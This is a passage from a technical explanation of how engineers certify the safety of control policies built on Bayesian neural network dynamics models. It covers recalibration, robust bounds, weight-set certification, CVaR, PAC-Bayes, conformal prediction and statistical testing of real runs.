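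An engineer can also check the model's predictions against held-back transitions from the real plant, then adjust the model until events with a predicted probability of 90% happen about 90% of the time. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to learned dynamics models and reports consistently better planning and exploration. On a simulated running robot, the calibrated system matched the best results with half as many samples as the leading method.

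Recalibrating the model on held-out transitions needs no exact posterior, takes little computation and can correct a wrong noise variance. But it calibrates predictions only on average over those transitions. Suppose a model reports a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, while the actual errors have a standard deviation of 0.76 in 95% of transitions and 3 in the rest. The overall error variance is about 1, so the model passes a check that compares this variance with the reported one. If a new policy mostly encounters transitions like the other 5%, the reported standard deviation will usually be a third of the actual one.

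Recalibration can make a poor posterior worse. In the two-weight example, nearly all the held-out inputs resemble $(1,-1)$, where mean-field inference gives a variance of $0.38\,s^2$ instead of the correct $0.2\,s^2$. Rescaling the weight variances to fit those inputs will typically narrow $q$. The variance at $(1,1)$ then falls from a tenth of the correct value to about a nineteenth, and a policy that uses inputs like $(1,1)$ may get a higher certificate than before.

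One-step calibration also can't detect the error from redrawing the weights at every step, because redrawing leaves the distribution of each single step unchanged. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends drawing an unknown but fixed mass only once per trajectory.

Engineers can calibrate predictions over several steps instead. *HopCast* (2025) found that an ensemble's uncertainty usually grows with the number of networks, but sometimes levels off while the model is still overconfident. Multi-step calibration also requires trajectories recorded under the current policy. If they come from an earlier policy, the calibration data will again cover the wrong states.

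The verifier has to use the corrected distribution. Rescaling the network's outputs after prediction leaves $q$ unchanged, so the verifier of Wicker and colleagues would still certify the uncorrected model. The engineer has to change the weight distribution or the noise variance and then certify again.

### Let the predictive distribution vary in the recursion

If $q$ may be wrong by a limited amount, the engineer can include that error in the certificate. At every state she considers all next-state distributions within a total variation distance $d$ of the one the model predicts, and uses the worst. In the simplest version of the closed-loop algorithm, this changes one line:

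$$K_k(c) = v\left(\eta^n\int_H q(w)\,dw - d\right),$$

with zero in place of any negative result. A distribution within $d$ of the model's can take at most $d$ of the probability away from the good cells, so the bound holds for all of them. The extra subtraction takes practically no computing time.

The guarantee now also covers the exact posterior, if its predictive distribution is within $d$ of the model's at every state. But the certificate can fall considerably. With a distance of 0.01 per step over 50 steps, the general bound allows a loss of up to 0.5. For a policy that would otherwise succeed with certainty after 50 steps, a sharper calculation gives a loss of $1-0.99^{50}\approx 0.39$.

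A distance that depends on the state makes the certificate less conservative than a single worst-case distance. Suppose a trajectory spends two of its 50 steps in a poorly explored gap where $d=0.2$ and the other 48 in familiar territory where $d=0.001$. If the policy would otherwise always succeed, its certified success probability is $0.8^2\times0.999^{48}\approx0.61$. Using $d=0.2$ at every step would reduce it to $0.8^{50}\approx10^{-5}$. Optimising the policy for this certificate also penalises entering the gap, a penalty that is missing under an overconfident $q$.

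Choosing $d$ is difficult. The engineer could compare $q$ with a long HMC run in each cell, but any error in that run would affect the estimate. Even separate HMC chains differed by 0.074 on average in the large image study, and at that distance only 2% would be left after 50 steps.

Protecting against the model gap in this way is even harder. A plant without noise always moves to a single next state, and the total variation distance between a single point and a Gaussian is 1. Even a plant with the assumed noise and exactly the predicted mean is at a total variation distance of 0.17 from the model if epistemic uncertainty doubles the predictive variance. A set based on Wasserstein distance would suit such plants better, but the verifier would then need a new worst-case calculation. *VeRecycle* studies the related problem of which guarantees remain valid after a certified system's dynamics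 change.

### Certify a set of weights

One can also try to avoid probabilities altogether. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) study systems with known dynamics in which the BNN is the policy. A Gaussian posterior gives some probability to every weight vector, including unsafe ones, so a policy that samples from it is almost never completely safe. They look for a box around the posterior means in which every network is safe, and make the controller reject any sampled weights outside it.

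The proof uses an invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state. The system can't leave this set while its weights come from the box. A second neural network represents the set, and a solver searches for a state and a weight vector that break one of these conditions. If the solver finds a counterexample, the method adds it to the training data, retrains the network and searches again. If the solver finds none, the system is safe for an unlimited time with weights from that box. The method then enlarges the box and repeats the search.

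Lechner and colleagues tested an unstable linear system, a pendulum and a collision-avoidance task. When only the weights from the second layer on were Bayesian, they proved safety in all three tasks as long as each weight stayed within two standard deviations of its mean. When the weights in every layer were Bayesian, the proven range shrank to between 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations, depending on the task. The six searches for these proofs took between 40 seconds and 15 minutes. Without retraining on counterexamples, only one of the six succeeded.

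The safety of the restricted policy doesn't depend on how $q$ distributes its mass inside the box, but $q$ still determines the centre of the box and how well the policy does its task. The restriction can be severe, because a box of two standard deviations holds almost none of the posterior mass in a network with hundreds of weights.

Rejecting weights makes the system safe here because the network is the controller. If the network is instead a model of the plant, rejecting a dangerous weight vector doesn't stop the real plant from behaving as those weights describe. One can still prove that the policy succeeds for every plant described by some set of weights, and then use the posterior to estimate the probability that the real plant is one of them.

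This would greatly improve on the existing closed-loop certificate because the posterior mass would enter the bound only once. If the set has 95% of the exact posterior mass and the policy works for every member, the success probability is at least 0.95 for any horizon, ignoring noise. Applying a factor of 0.95 at each of 50 steps would reduce the bound to about 0.08. The noise must also be bounded, but truncating each of the 200 noise values in a 50-step run at five standard deviations excludes only about 0.0001 of the probability.

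The set would have to be large. For 554 independent weights, a central box with 95% of the mass extends 3.9 standard deviations each way, and interval arithmetic may be too loose to prove anything about it. Shen and Chou have made this kind of calculation more practical. They certified reachable sets for learned dynamics in up to 72 dimensions and tested their approach on real hardware. It requires limits on the uncertainty, which can come from physical knowledge, such as the largest load a vehicle can carry. The proof then doesn't need a posterior. If the limits come from $q$ instead, an overconfident posterior makes the set too small. In a single direction, an interval meant to hold 95% of the mass holds only 49% if the standard deviation is three times too small.

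### Guarantees that need less from q

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, bound the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst outcomes, instead of the average of all outcomes. They sample inputs and weights, compute the CVaR of the outputs and add an error margin that holds with a chosen confidence. They scored a classifier of clothing pictures from −1 (confidently right) to 1 (confidently wrong). Depending on the kind of disturbance, the average score was between −0.19 and −0.12, but the worst quarter averaged between 0.85 and 0.96.

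The weights still come from $q$, so the margin covers sampling error but not inference error. A standard property of CVaR gives some protection against inference error. The average over the worst quarter under $q$ equals the highest average under any distribution whose density is at most four times that of $q$. If the failure probability is 0.02 under $q$, it is at most 0.08 under any of those distributions.

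This helps if $q$ is somewhat too wide. It doesn't help with the mean-field posterior in the two-weight example, because the exact posterior is wider in one direction and the ratio of the densities there has no upper limit. Focusing on rare outcomes also takes more samples. For a model of a robot arm, a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence required 69,923 samples for the overall average and 1.1 million for the worst quarter. Zhang and colleagues leave closed-loop systems to future work.

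PAC-Bayes bounds drop the requirement that $q$ be a posterior at all. Let $R(w)$ be the probability that network $w$ mispredicts a new transition by more than some tolerance, and $\hat R(w)$ the share of $n$ recorded transitions on which it does so. A common form of the bound states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data,

$$\mathbb E_q[R(w)] \le \mathbb E_q[\hat R(w)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(w)) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

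for every distribution $q$ at once. The prior $p(w)$ must not depend on the data, but it doesn't have to be correct. With 7,500 transitions, $\delta=0.05$ and a divergence of 50 nats from the prior, the square root is about 0.06. With 1,000 nats it is 0.26. Even 0.06 is too much to lose at each of 50 steps. The bound also assumes independent transitions from one fixed distribution, while a learner that keeps changing its policy collects neither.

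The scenario approach also gives a guarantee directly from samples. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) trains a neural network as a certificate of safety or reach-avoid behavior and uses the scenario approach to bound the risk that the certificate fails on new data. The method doesn't use a posterior over weights, so a poor posterior can't invalidate the guarantee, but the new data must come from the same source as the samples.

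In conformal prediction, the engineer computes an error score for each of $n$ held-out transitions and uses a high-ranking score as the radius of a prediction region. The region contains the next state with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if the new transition and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. This guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a very bad model produces very large regions. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) uses this method to obtain one-step safety for a robot with approximate dynamics. It chains the one-step regions together to plan several steps ahead, but explicitly makes no theoretical safety claim for those plans, because the later inputs may not be exchangeable with the calibration data.

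Treating each complete run as one data point avoids the problem. If an engineer records 19 independent runs of the final policy, a 20th run will score no higher than the largest of their scores with probability at least 0.95. If the tube which that largest score defines around the predicted trajectory reaches the goal and misses the obstacles, the 20th run does too with at least that probability. This probability is an average over all the sets of 19 runs she might have recorded, so it can be below 0.95 for the particular set she has. She also has to run the final policy on the plant.

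### Run the plant, and use the certificate to choose the tests

If she can run the real system enough times, she can estimate the success probability directly and close all three gaps at once. The calculation that Michelmore and colleagues used for their driving simulator also applies to real runs, and it shows that 738 runs are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.05 at 95% confidence. This assumes that the runs are independent, the starting states come from a fixed distribution, and the policy and plant don't change.

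Fewer runs are enough if none fails. A policy with a success probability of 0.99 or less has at most a

$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$$

chance of succeeding 299 times in a row. So 299 runs without failure support a success probability above 99% with 95% confidence. For 99.9%, the engineer needs 2,995. Even that may be too low a target, since Lechner and colleagues note that 99.9% safety is insufficient for a fleet of millions of vehicles. A test plan that tolerates one failure needs 473 runs for the 99% claim, and she must choose that plan in advance. Carrying on after an unexpected failure and then applying the larger number would overstate the confidence.

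Testing can be expensive. If the true success probability is 0.9, the first failure comes on the tenth run on average, and it may destroy the vehicle. With a certificate, an engineer can reject a bad policy before anyone runs it, and can compare many policies without a new set of real runs for each.

The certificate covers every starting state in a cell, while a test campaign estimates the average success rate over the starting states. Suppose the policy always fails from 0.5% of the starting states and succeeds from all the others. There is a 22% chance that 299 random runs miss the failures. The resulting claim of 99% success is then true on average, but the policy still fails whenever it starts from one of those states. Low values on a map of certificates show where the model predicts failures, so engineers can test there first, although a low value may only reflect a loose verifier. They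 should also test poorly explored regions with high values, because an overconfident posterior may have produced those values.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes a way to combine the two for other learned certificates. One samples starting states from the region that the certificate marks as safe, runs the closed loop forward from them, and derives a probabilistic guarantee for the region from the results. For a BNN certificate, the region could be all cells with a value of at least 0.9. If 299 runs of the plant from random points in that region all succeed, the 99% claim holds for the region as a whole even if $q$ is poor, because the posterior only helped to choose where to test. An engineer who tries ten regions and keeps the best one needs 528 successful runs in each for the same overall confidence.
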